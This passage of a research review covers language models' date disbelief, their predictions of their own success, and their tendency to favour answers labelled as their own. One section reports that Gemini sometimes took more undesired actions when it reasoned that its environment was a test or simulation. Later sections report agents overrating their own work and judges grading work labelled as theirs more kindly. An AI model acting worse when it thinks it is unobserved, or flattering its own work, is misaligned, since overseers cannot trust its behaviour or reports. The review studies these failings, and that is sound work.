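Later training does not seem to change such traits much. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions whose training stopped after supervised fine-tuning. The finished models and the earlier versions had very similar scores on a range of safety tests.

These experiments give good evidence about where the doubt comes from, but less about how strong it is, because they count a response whether the model briefly wonders about the date or flatly denies it. The trait is also not unique to Gemini. One reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test and found date disbelief in both Google's open Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with not much more in Gemma.

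### Observations of a "hypothetical" present

Users have published many examples from Gemini's reasoning, which Google displays in summarized form. These examples show what form the behaviour takes, but not how common it is, because people picked them for being striking.

In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), Jeff Kaufman asked Gemini 3 about the American vice president hosting a radio show. The search tool was on and the prompt gave the correct date, 12 February 2026. Gemini's reasoning still described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and inferred that it was being tested. It even treated the stated date as evidence for this. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026, it considered whether the system clock was wrong. Kaufman reports that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after much wasted effort.

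*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3, when asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI, treated it in its reasoning as "a purely fictional scenario" because the date was November 2025. In another conversation, the model denied that Gemini 3 existed. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user quotes Gemini 3's predecessor attributing correct 2025 dates to a faulty clock on the user's machine.

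A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to dispel than a suspicion that the user is lying. If the environment is a simulation, the model should expect convincing search results there too, so more searching can't help it determine whether it is in one. Its conclusion depends on how likely it thought a test was to begin with.

A model that thinks nothing is real may also take more risks. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* reports that Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions when it reasoned that its environment was contrived, typically because it saw the environment as a puzzle to solve or a simulation without consequences. Such a belief would lower the model's threshold for acting. For example, an agent might have 1 to gain and 9 to lose, like the robot with the tray. If it is 95% sure that failure would harm nobody, its expected loss from failure is 0.45, so its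 threshold falls from 0.9 to $0.45/1.45$, or about 0.31.

### Do newer models still do this?

In May 2026, the company Opper asked six models what year it was and let them read one another's answers (*What year is it today?*). GPT-5.5 correctly answered 2026, citing a date in its context, and persuaded the small model Ministral 3 8B. Gemini 3.1 Pro insisted on 2024 and claimed that its system environment confirmed this, though a correct clock would have shown 2026. GLM 5.1 also chose 2024, based on its training data. Kimi K2.6 declined to name a year. Claude Opus 4.7 noted that its data reached into 2025 and that models typically stay in use for a year or more after their cut-off. These were the right premises for the calculation above, but it left out the last step and answered 2025.

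This was a single demonstration, and newer versions of the models have since come out. There appears to be no published test of whether Gemini 4, Google's current generation, has the same date confusion.

### When suspicion is reasonable

Gemini's suspicions have some basis. Users do lie to models, and developers do test them in invented settings with invented dates. van Adrichem and colleagues point out that a false year can also be used to attack a model, since researchers have built models that behave harmfully only when they take it to be a particular year. During training, a document dated a year ahead probably is fiction, so disbelief may be the right response then and become wrong only when the model is in use and the date has arrived.

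Suspecting the evidence is different from being certain about the date, as a calculation shows. Suppose hoaxes are so common that the model would see the same evidence half the time even if the year were not 2025.

| Prior credence in 2025 | After the evidence, if hoaxes are rare (1%) | After the evidence, if hoaxes are common (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 95% |

A model that is very suspicious of the evidence but has a sensible prior still ends up 95% sure of the right year. It learns little from the evidence, but its prior already favored that year. A model that trusts the evidence but starts out almost certain that the year is 2024 stays wrong.

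Gemini's reasoning also confuses the question of whether the evidence is fake with the question of what year it is. Even if a document is a forgery or the conversation is a test, the year need not be 2024, because people forge documents and run tests after the cut-off too. A model that doubted itself as well as the user would set the suspect document aside and return to its estimate of 20 months after the cut-off. It would also look for evidence the user could not have faked, such as its own search, and revise its view if the results contradicted it.

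## How well language models predict their own success

A language model can be wrong about its own abilities, just as it can be wrong about the date. Knowing an answer is also different from being able to finish a task. A model can name the capital of France by recalling one fact, but to fix a bug in a program it has to find the right files, edit them, run tests and notice when something has gone wrong, and a mistake at any stage can spoil the result. The use of a prediction also depends on when it is made. Before an attempt, it can help an agent avoid a task it would fail. During the attempt, it can help the agent decide whether to stop, and afterwards it can help show whether someone needs to check the work.

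*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* traces this research to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who asked language models for the probability that they knew an answer. The models did better than chance at predicting which questions they would get right.

### Two ways for a prediction to be wrong

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, gives each an 80% chance of success and completes three. It is overconfident by 50 percentage points. Lowering every estimate to 30% would make it perfectly calibrated, but the identical estimates still wouldn't help anyone choose among the tasks.

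Another agent gives 90% to the three tasks it will complete and 80% to the seven it will fail. Its average estimate, 83%, is even further from its actual success rate of 30%, but its discrimination is perfect, and anyone who knows its record can learn to treat 80% as a sign that it will fail. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The first agent scores 0.5 both before and after the correction, and the second scores 1. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate can repair calibration but not discrimination, because it leaves the order of the estimates unchanged.

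*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research and finds that studies disagree about how well models judge themselves. The results depend largely on the task and on when researchers ask the model to judge itself.

### Contracts that can lose money

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt each task. They turned off extended reasoning so that models could not solve a task in their hidden reasoning before predicting the result. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced.

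Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at estimating their success rate or at telling the two kinds of task apart. Claude models did improve at both with capability, but most were still worse at telling the tasks apart than several of the Llama and GPT models.

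In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in turn, each for one Python task. The model could decline, or accept and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them on average. Always accepting or always declining would therefore break even on average, while a model that predicted its own success perfectly would average 50 cents per contract. The researchers showed the model the results of the contracts it had accepted, and told it in the prompt to treat failures as a sign of overconfidence. They ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

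Only some models learned from failure. GPT-4.1 accepted almost as many contracts at the end as at the start and earned roughly nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half the time, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model lowered its average estimate all the way to 50%.

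Claude 3.5 Sonnet's discrimination did not improve, and the other successful models' improved only slightly. But a model can earn more from the discrimination it already has by lowering its estimates. Suppose a model can solve half the tasks it is offered, and it gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, so it accepts any task it rates above 50%. It gives 90% to seven in ten of the tasks it can solve and to three in ten of those it can't, and 70% to all the rest. It therefore accepts everything and breaks even. If it lowers every estimate by 30 points, it accepts only the tasks it now rates at 60%. It succeeds at 70% of those and earns an average of 20 cents per contract offered. Its AUROC is 0.70 both before and after the change.

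Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates fell by much less than that. It still turned down half the contracts because it required a stated chance of success above 50%, and a small drop put many contracts below that cut-off. All the models were cautious in this way. For each model, the researchers found the cut-off that best separated accepted from declined contracts, letting it vary with the model's winnings so far. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their estimates, so the losses came from the estimates.

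The consistent cut-offs are good evidence that the estimates guided the choices. The researchers also calculated how much each model valued its winnings and found that it always preferred more money to less. This adds little, because any cut-off between 0% and 100% would imply that preference when the stakes are one dollar. A model that maximized average profit would have used a cut-off of exactly 50%. The models were more cautious than that, which happened to offset some of their overconfidence.

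### Predictions during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models about 500 software repairs, with up to 70 actions for each, and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every action. They expected the predictions to improve as a model became familiar with a task, but all the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to solve, so at first they got better at telling those tasks from the ones they would fail. Their confidence then gradually rose on the failing tasks too, and they became worse at telling the two apart than they had been at the start. Models that reasoned at length before acting predicted no better than the others.

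*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026) used 100 harder software tasks and three models that were then new. One copy of a model did the work, and another estimated the first copy's chance of success. The second copy could read files but not run tests. It made estimates before the attempt, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished patch (the proposed code change). In a variant of the final review, it was instructed to look for bugs first.

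| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted afterwards, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC afterwards, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

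The models were slightly worse at telling success from failure after seeing the finished patch than before starting work, although with 100 tasks this difference could be chance. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, the estimated chance of success before the attempt was 45%, because the repair depended on the exact name of a setting that the agent could not look up. The model reviewing the finished patch judged its logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

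The models' confidence fell as they worked. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters. But confidence fell by similar amounts whether the agent went on to succeed or fail. Claude's fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). At the halfway point, its average estimate was only 10 points too high, but its AUROC was 0.52, meaning its estimates distinguished successes from failures barely better than chance.

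Claude models grew more confident as they worked in one study and less confident in the other. Different models and harder tasks may explain this, but the way the researchers asked about confidence may also matter. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. In the later study, the researchers gave a record of the work to a separate copy of the agent and told it to consider whether the agent seemed confused.

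Agents can judge some finished work well. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, research obscure or expert-level questions on the web and state their confidence at every step. Their average AUROC was 0.85 at the last step, but no higher than 0.60 halfway through a run and still below 0.70 nine-tenths of the way through. The agents often switched lines of search, on average 8.5 times per run in one set of questions, so an early estimate often concerned a search they later abandoned. Retrying after a low final estimate worked better than interrupting a run.

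The type of task probably explains part of the difference between 0.85 here and near chance for the software reviews. An agent can often check a candidate answer against the clues in the question, whereas a patch can look right and still fail tests the agent has not seen.

Failed runs often show no sign of failure at the end. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by Claude, GPT, Gemini and several Chinese models on software, computer-use and science tasks. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was correct on its own.

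After a first mistake, the agents failed the task 69.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of these runs they never acknowledged the mistake. They usually noticed a mistake only when they received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed about one time in seven. The figures on noticing are less certain than the location of the mistakes, because other language models judged whether the agents had noticed from their written reasoning.

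Agents that noticed their mistakes more often did not recover from them more often. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests pointed them to the error. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. An agent's success may therefore depend more on the feedback it gets from its environment than on how well it monitors itself.

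People seem better than language models at lowering their estimates of their own performance after attempting a task. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores at trivia, sketch identification and other tasks, and then to estimate how they had done. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university account of the study, reports that both groups were overconfident beforehand. A person who predicted 18 correct answers and got 15 would typically estimate 16 afterwards. The chatbots did not lower their estimates in this way and, if anything, became more overconfident. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.

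These totals measure only calibration. Barkan and colleagues point out that the chatbots in this study discriminated about as well as people, or better. The researchers collected the data over two years from successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and two Claude models, all now old.

### Prompts and outside controls

The prompt to find bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it did so only by lowering estimates almost equally for patches that worked (11 points) and patches that failed (12 points). Rescaling the model's original estimates to fit its past results reduced the average gap between estimated and actual success to 1 point, compared with 30 points using the prompt. But because the original estimates barely distinguish working patches from failing ones, rescaling puts most of them near the average success rate of 35%, so they don't show which patches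 need checking.

Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on failures would make it easier to tell working patches from failing ones, but neither model's difference was statistically significant. In one task, a small, tidy patch that later failed was given an 85% chance of success in an ordinary review. The estimate was 25% in the bug-finding review, which found that another part of the program would still leave out the information the patch was meant to add. A bug-finding review cost about 52 cents, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary one.

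Asking models to rate something other than their confidence may also help predict failure. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves on several scales. Ratings of how much effort the task had taken, or of the model's ability to do it, usually predicted failure better than ratings of confidence. The best scale for each model raised AUROC by about 7 to 10 points out of 100. Choosing the best of seven scales after seeing the results probably exaggerates this gain, but effort was the best scale often enough that chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

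A model could also use its past results, if someone supplied them. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this on 16 mostly older models, including Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each task had two parts from different subjects, and the models could answer, use a tool or pass a part on. The study measured how often a model chose to answer in one of its weak subjects and got it wrong.

| What the model received | Wrong answers given alone in weak subjects |
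|---|---|
| No information about its record | 60.0% |
| Its own scores by subject | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside system that used the scores to decide for it | 14.3% |

The scores alone made no difference. The outside system's advantage is smaller than it looks, because this measure never counts a part as a failure once the system hands it off, even if the recipient gets it wrong. When Wang used a helper that solved about half of the parts handed off, overall success rose from 37% to 47.5%.

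Wang concludes that models partly know their weaknesses but don't act on that knowledge, whereas Barkan and colleagues found that models' choices followed their estimates. These findings could both be right, because the models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment estimated their chance of success on the specific task just before deciding. Wang's models received a score for a whole subject and may never have used it to lower their estimate for the specific task. Wang's separate evidence of overconfidence, the "MIRROR gap", is weaker. It is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and when it doesn't, so it compares two sets of results rather than a prediction with a result.

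### Training a model to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step the probability that its current attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, the training method compared every one of those statements with the outcome. A stated probability $c$ earned a reward of

$$1 - (c - Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance is $p$, the average reward is $1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$, which is highest when $c = p$. An agent with a 20% chance of success earns 0.84 on average by stating 20%, but only 0.35 by stating 90%. Exaggerating therefore never pays on average.

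In a text game of household tasks, calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual success, fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. Most of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average stated probability fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error.

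Discrimination also improved, but less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control agent, trained only to write its confidence in the right format, reached 0.71. Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, so that differences in difficulty could not raise the AUROC. In this comparison, it was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterward, which was not a significant improvement. The agent had learned to recognize early which tasks it tends to fail, which could help someone decide which tasks to give it. It had not learned to recognize which attempts were going wrong, so its confidence would not help someone decide when to stop it.

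In a second text game, training did improve discrimination between attempts at the same task, by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the improvement disappeared over the full attempt. Training did not reduce the share of tasks the agent completed in either game, so predictions can improve without lowering performance. These results come from one small, old model in simple environments, and it is unclear how far they apply to larger agents.

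Rahman and colleagues instead trained a separate checker, a small model called Scout, on the annotated runs to find an agent's first mistake. Scout did this more accurately than much larger general-purpose models. When it chose among several attempts at each task in a set of computer-terminal problems, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. A developer can therefore make an agent's results more reliable without making the agent better at assessing itself.

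### How often the newest models guess

None of these studies tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis has recent figures on how often these models guess rather than decline to answer. It asks difficult factual questions, rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones by the same amount and scores declined questions as zero. Under that scoring, a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

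The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

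The rate can change quickly between versions. Gemini 3 Pro's was 88%, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a rate 38 points lower for its successor. The firm changed the questions in October 2026, so these figures are not directly comparable with newer ones.

A low rate shows that a model readily declines to answer, but not that it declines the right questions. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Before the questions changed, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

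A high hallucination rate does not prove overconfidence either. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 236 wrongly, and declines 164. Its hallucination rate is 59%, but 72% of the answers it gave were right. If it had given each of those answers a 72% chance of being right, it would have been well calibrated and right to answer. To find out whether a model is overconfident, a tester would have to ask for a probability with every answer.

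## Whether language models doubt others more than themselves

A model that overrates its own work may overrate everyone else's too. Suppose it gives every answer it reads a 90% chance of being correct, whoever wrote it, and only 60% of them are. The model is overconfident, but it does not trust itself more than it trusts others. The evidence on coding agents leaves this possibility open. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, the overconfident estimates came from one copy of a model judging another copy's work, and the evidence that models favoured their own work was mixed.

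### Changing only the label

To detect an asymmetry, an experimenter has to keep an answer the same and change only who appears to have given it. This is difficult with people, who remember what they said, but easier with language models, because a chat model reads the conversation as one text with markers showing which parts are the user's and which are its own. The experimenter can put any sentence in the model's part, and the model usually has no other record of what it wrote. The asymmetry is the model's confidence in an answer labelled as its own, minus its confidence in the same answer labelled as someone else's.

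A model can be right to have more confidence in its own answers than in other people's. Suppose it answers 80% of questions correctly, its users answer 50% correctly, and it has no other way to check a particular answer. It should then be 80% confident in its own answers and 50% confident in theirs. The experimenter therefore also has to compare the model's confidence with how often the answers are right.

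### Confidence in an answer

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They presented each of the four options in turn, once as the model's own answer and once in the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. They later repeated the test with GPT-5.2.

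| How the researchers measured confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answers, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying "true" | 16 points | 8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

One of the four options is correct whether the answers are labelled as the user's or the model's own, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the open models' totals were 135% to 243% for the user's answers and 198% to 315% for their own. The models were overconfident about both, but more so about their own. The gap ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model's percentages to 46 points for the larger Qwen model on the verbal scale.

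A model normally outputs the answer it rates best, so it could reasonably infer that it had grounds for any answer in its own message, even though here the researchers had inserted the answers. But the gap also appeared with answers the models had generated themselves. On school mathematics problems it averaged between 10 and 20 points, and the extra confidence made calibration worse. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the gap, because the researchers asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

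### Errors in the model's own text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct mistakes, not how confident they are. In the simplest case, the text states that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and the model then continues. The other problems were multi-step mathematics, some with planted errors and some with errors that language models had really made. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

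$$1 - \frac{\text{share of correct final answers when the error is the model's}}{\text{share of correct final answers when the error is the user's}}.$$

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without first reasoning at length. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

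The models could evidently recognize many of these errors, since they corrected the same errors in users' messages. After a user's error, the model starts a new reply, which is a natural place to object, whereas after its own error it is continuing a reply that may already look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate this difference from the change in who is labeled as the author, and so attributes the effect to the model's role in the conversation, not to authorship as such.

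Tests with planted errors also exaggerate how much the label matters in ordinary use. Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, but labeled them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have caught some of these because they looked a second time, not because the label changed. So a model would probably miss most of its own uncorrected errors in anyone else's work too.

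In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim, word for word, in a user's message, in the output of a tool such as a calculator, or in a block of stored memory. They tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each. In ten of the combinations, repeating the claim in the most effective of these places raised the share of errors the model explicitly rejected by 23 to 93 percentage points. In mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B rejected none of the planted claims when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but 87% when they also appeared in memory.

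This comparison is flawed because repeating a claim draws attention to it. Chen and colleagues partly tested for this by marking the repeated claim with brackets or tags that didn't attribute it to an outside source. They found that these marks accounted for part of the improvement and the outside label for the rest. They also counted a correction only if the model named the error and rejected it. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so the outside label did more to make them report errors than to improve their final answers.

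### Debates between equals

In Prasad and Nguyen's *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten models held 60 three-round debates on six policy questions. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 73% after the first speech to 83% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were at least 75%, although only one could win.

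This design relies on the fact that two debaters' chances of winning must add up to 100%, so it doesn't need to change any labels. In the clearest version, each model debated a copy of itself. The models' average confidence that they would win rose from 64% to 75% during the debate. When the researchers told them that their chance was exactly 50%, it still rose from 50% to 57%. If one side had the easier case, its confidence should have risen by as much as the other side's fell, leaving the average unchanged.

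Each model stated its chance of winning before reading its opponent's speech for that round, so it had always seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. It should have expected the speech it hadn't read to be about as good as its own, but its rise in confidence suggests it did not. Models told they faced a highly skilled debater started just as confident, at 64%, but their confidence then rose by 7 points instead of 11. Asking models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise to 3 points.

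The experiment would have been stronger if a third copy of the model had read the same speeches and estimated each side's chances. Its estimates would have shown whether the debaters favoured themselves or whether models give too much weight to whichever argument they have just read.

### Predictions of the model's own conduct

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models about their own behaviour, such as how often they would break a policy, lie under pressure or give up a correct answer when a user objected. They asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", then measured what each model did. They used nine sets of tests and 12 models, counting three frontier models twice because they tested them with and without reasoning.

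Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. When they saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.24 with their own behaviour across situations, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Their predictions about AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.28 with that behaviour, and the average of the other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35.

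But the models did describe themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On the six sets of tests where a high rate meant harmful conduct, they predicted a rate 15 points lower for themselves than for others when they had only a description of the situation, and 9 points lower when they saw the questions. On a test of ability, they predicted a higher score for themselves. This resembles the overplacement that Moore and Healy describe in people.

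Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing their main results, so it needs to be replicated. The result may also reflect a trained reluctance to admit misconduct rather than a belief about the self. On one of the test sets, when asked about themselves, models denied that they would do anything harmful, but they gave varied answers about AI agents in general.

### Labels and judges

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, and worry that a model will favour its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of labelling work as the judge's own or another's from the effect of a familiar writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200. The same models then graded the sets from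 1 to 7. Every element was a ready-made sentence, so no set carried its author's style.

When the sets were unlabelled, the models did not favour their own once the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness. Kimi K2.6, for example, graded its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly all the other judges also ranked Kimi's sets among the best. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B graded its own sets 0.90 points lower.

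The researchers then told the judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. All ten judges graded sets higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label, by 0.43 points on average. Who had really chosen the set made no significant difference. Compared with their grades without labels, six judges graded sets higher when they were labelled "own" and lower when they were labelled "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their grades for "own" sets, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its grades for "other" sets.

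In both directions of the title's "bidirectional bias", the labels favour the judge's own work. A follow-up with research proposals found one exception. Judges graded proposals presented as their own 0.20 points out of 10 higher overall, but rated them 0.12 points less feasible.

The judges couldn't recognize their own sets by style and had no correct answer to check against, so this is the clearest evidence that the label by itself affects their judgments. The models were fairly recent, though they didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

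### When models trust others more

Language models also tend to give in to users, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and others (2026) in which most of the models tested trusted a user's assertion over their own assertion about the same thing. This seems to contradict the extra confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. However, the users in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment only presented a question with an answer to check, without arguing for the answer or contradicting the model.

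*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports both tendencies in the same model. The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, which first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer, the opposite answer or an answer they did not reveal. Gemma then made a final choice, with its first answer either visible or hidden.

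| How often Gemma changed its answer | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Visible answer labelled as its own, all advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Visible answer labelled as its own, opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Visible answer labelled as another model's, all advice | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Showing Gemma its own answer made it much less likely to change that answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. When Gemma's own answer was visible and it received no informative advice, its final confidence was 21 points too high on average.

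It also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.3}{0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 0.56.$$

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, advice that disagreed with that answer changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 27%. Advice that agreed with it changed its confidence only about 1.1 times as much as it should have. Advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy should have had no effect, because it is no better than a coin toss. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

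A model can be overconfident or underconfident in its answer, depending on whether that answer is visible to it. When Gemma faced disagreement with its answer visible, its attachment to the answer largely offset its overreaction to the disagreement, and its final confidence was 9 points too high. When the answer was hidden, its final confidence was 30 points too low. Kumaran and colleagues also found the attachment to a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the overreaction in GPT-4o. They could not measure the overreaction in o1-preview because they had no access to its internal probabilities.

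Sycophancy alone doesn't explain the overreaction, because it would also make a model give too much weight to agreement. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may still contribute by making models too deferential to criticism.

### Why the label matters

Tsui attributes this to training data that contains few examples of self-correction. The example answers used in fine-tuning are mostly polished, and in five ordinary data sets the typical answer contained none of the words, such as "wait" or "however", that often introduce a correction. In two data sets generated by reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

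Several experiments support this account. Adding the word "Wait" after a model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced it by 76%, even though the tests were mostly about mathematics and fewer than 2% of the examples were. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than they corrected the user's.

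Tsui also examined the internal activity of two small models. The average difference between the activity after their own errors and after users' errors gave a direction that represented whose text it was. Shifting the activity towards "user" made the models correct more of their own errors, while a shift of the same size in a random direction generally did not. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activity along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

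A shortage of self-corrections can explain why a model carries on after a mistake, but not why it grades a list of story elements higher when told that it chose them. Chae and colleagues tested judges with reasoning switched on wherever possible, and being told this still affected their grades.

Another explanation is that text already in the conversation acts as a commitment, whoever wrote it. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with Gemma. When they showed it a wrong answer as its own in an easy task, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying. When they invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, Gemma stuck to its visible answer about as strongly as before, so it was not merely preferring what was written in the conversation to what it remembered from training. The same text had no such effect when it was labelled as another model's, so any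 commitment involved may be only to the model's own text.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it had good grounds for it. This is reasonable for someone who has forgotten the grounds. But a model that can work out the answer again would be counting the same knowledge twice. If it is 75% sure on a fresh look, and treats its earlier answer as independent advice that is right 75% of the time, its confidence becomes

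$$\frac{0.75^2}{0.75^2 + 0.25^2} = 0.90.$$

The earlier answer came from the same knowledge, so the model's confidence should have stayed close to 75%. This explanation fits the confidence experiments and the finding that the effect was absent when the answer came from another model. No experiment has tested it directly.

Familiar style is the weakest explanation here. Each model in the experiment by Chae and colleagues had recognizable tastes in story elements, and a simple program could identify which model had written a set about half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance. Yet the models favoured their own sets only when the sets were labelled. Style may still matter when models judge ordinary prose, which carries much stronger signs of its author.

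### Reviewing one's own work as someone else's

If the label causes part of the problem, a user can change it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend copying a model's answer into a user message before asking how confident the model is. In their multiple-choice tests, this lowered calibration error by an average of 10 to 26 percentage points, depending on the measure. The gap in confidence was especially wide for one group of wrong answers, which the models rated close to 0% when they were presented as the user's but up to 60% when they were presented as the models' own. For these answers, changing the label helps identify errors as well as lowering confidence in general.

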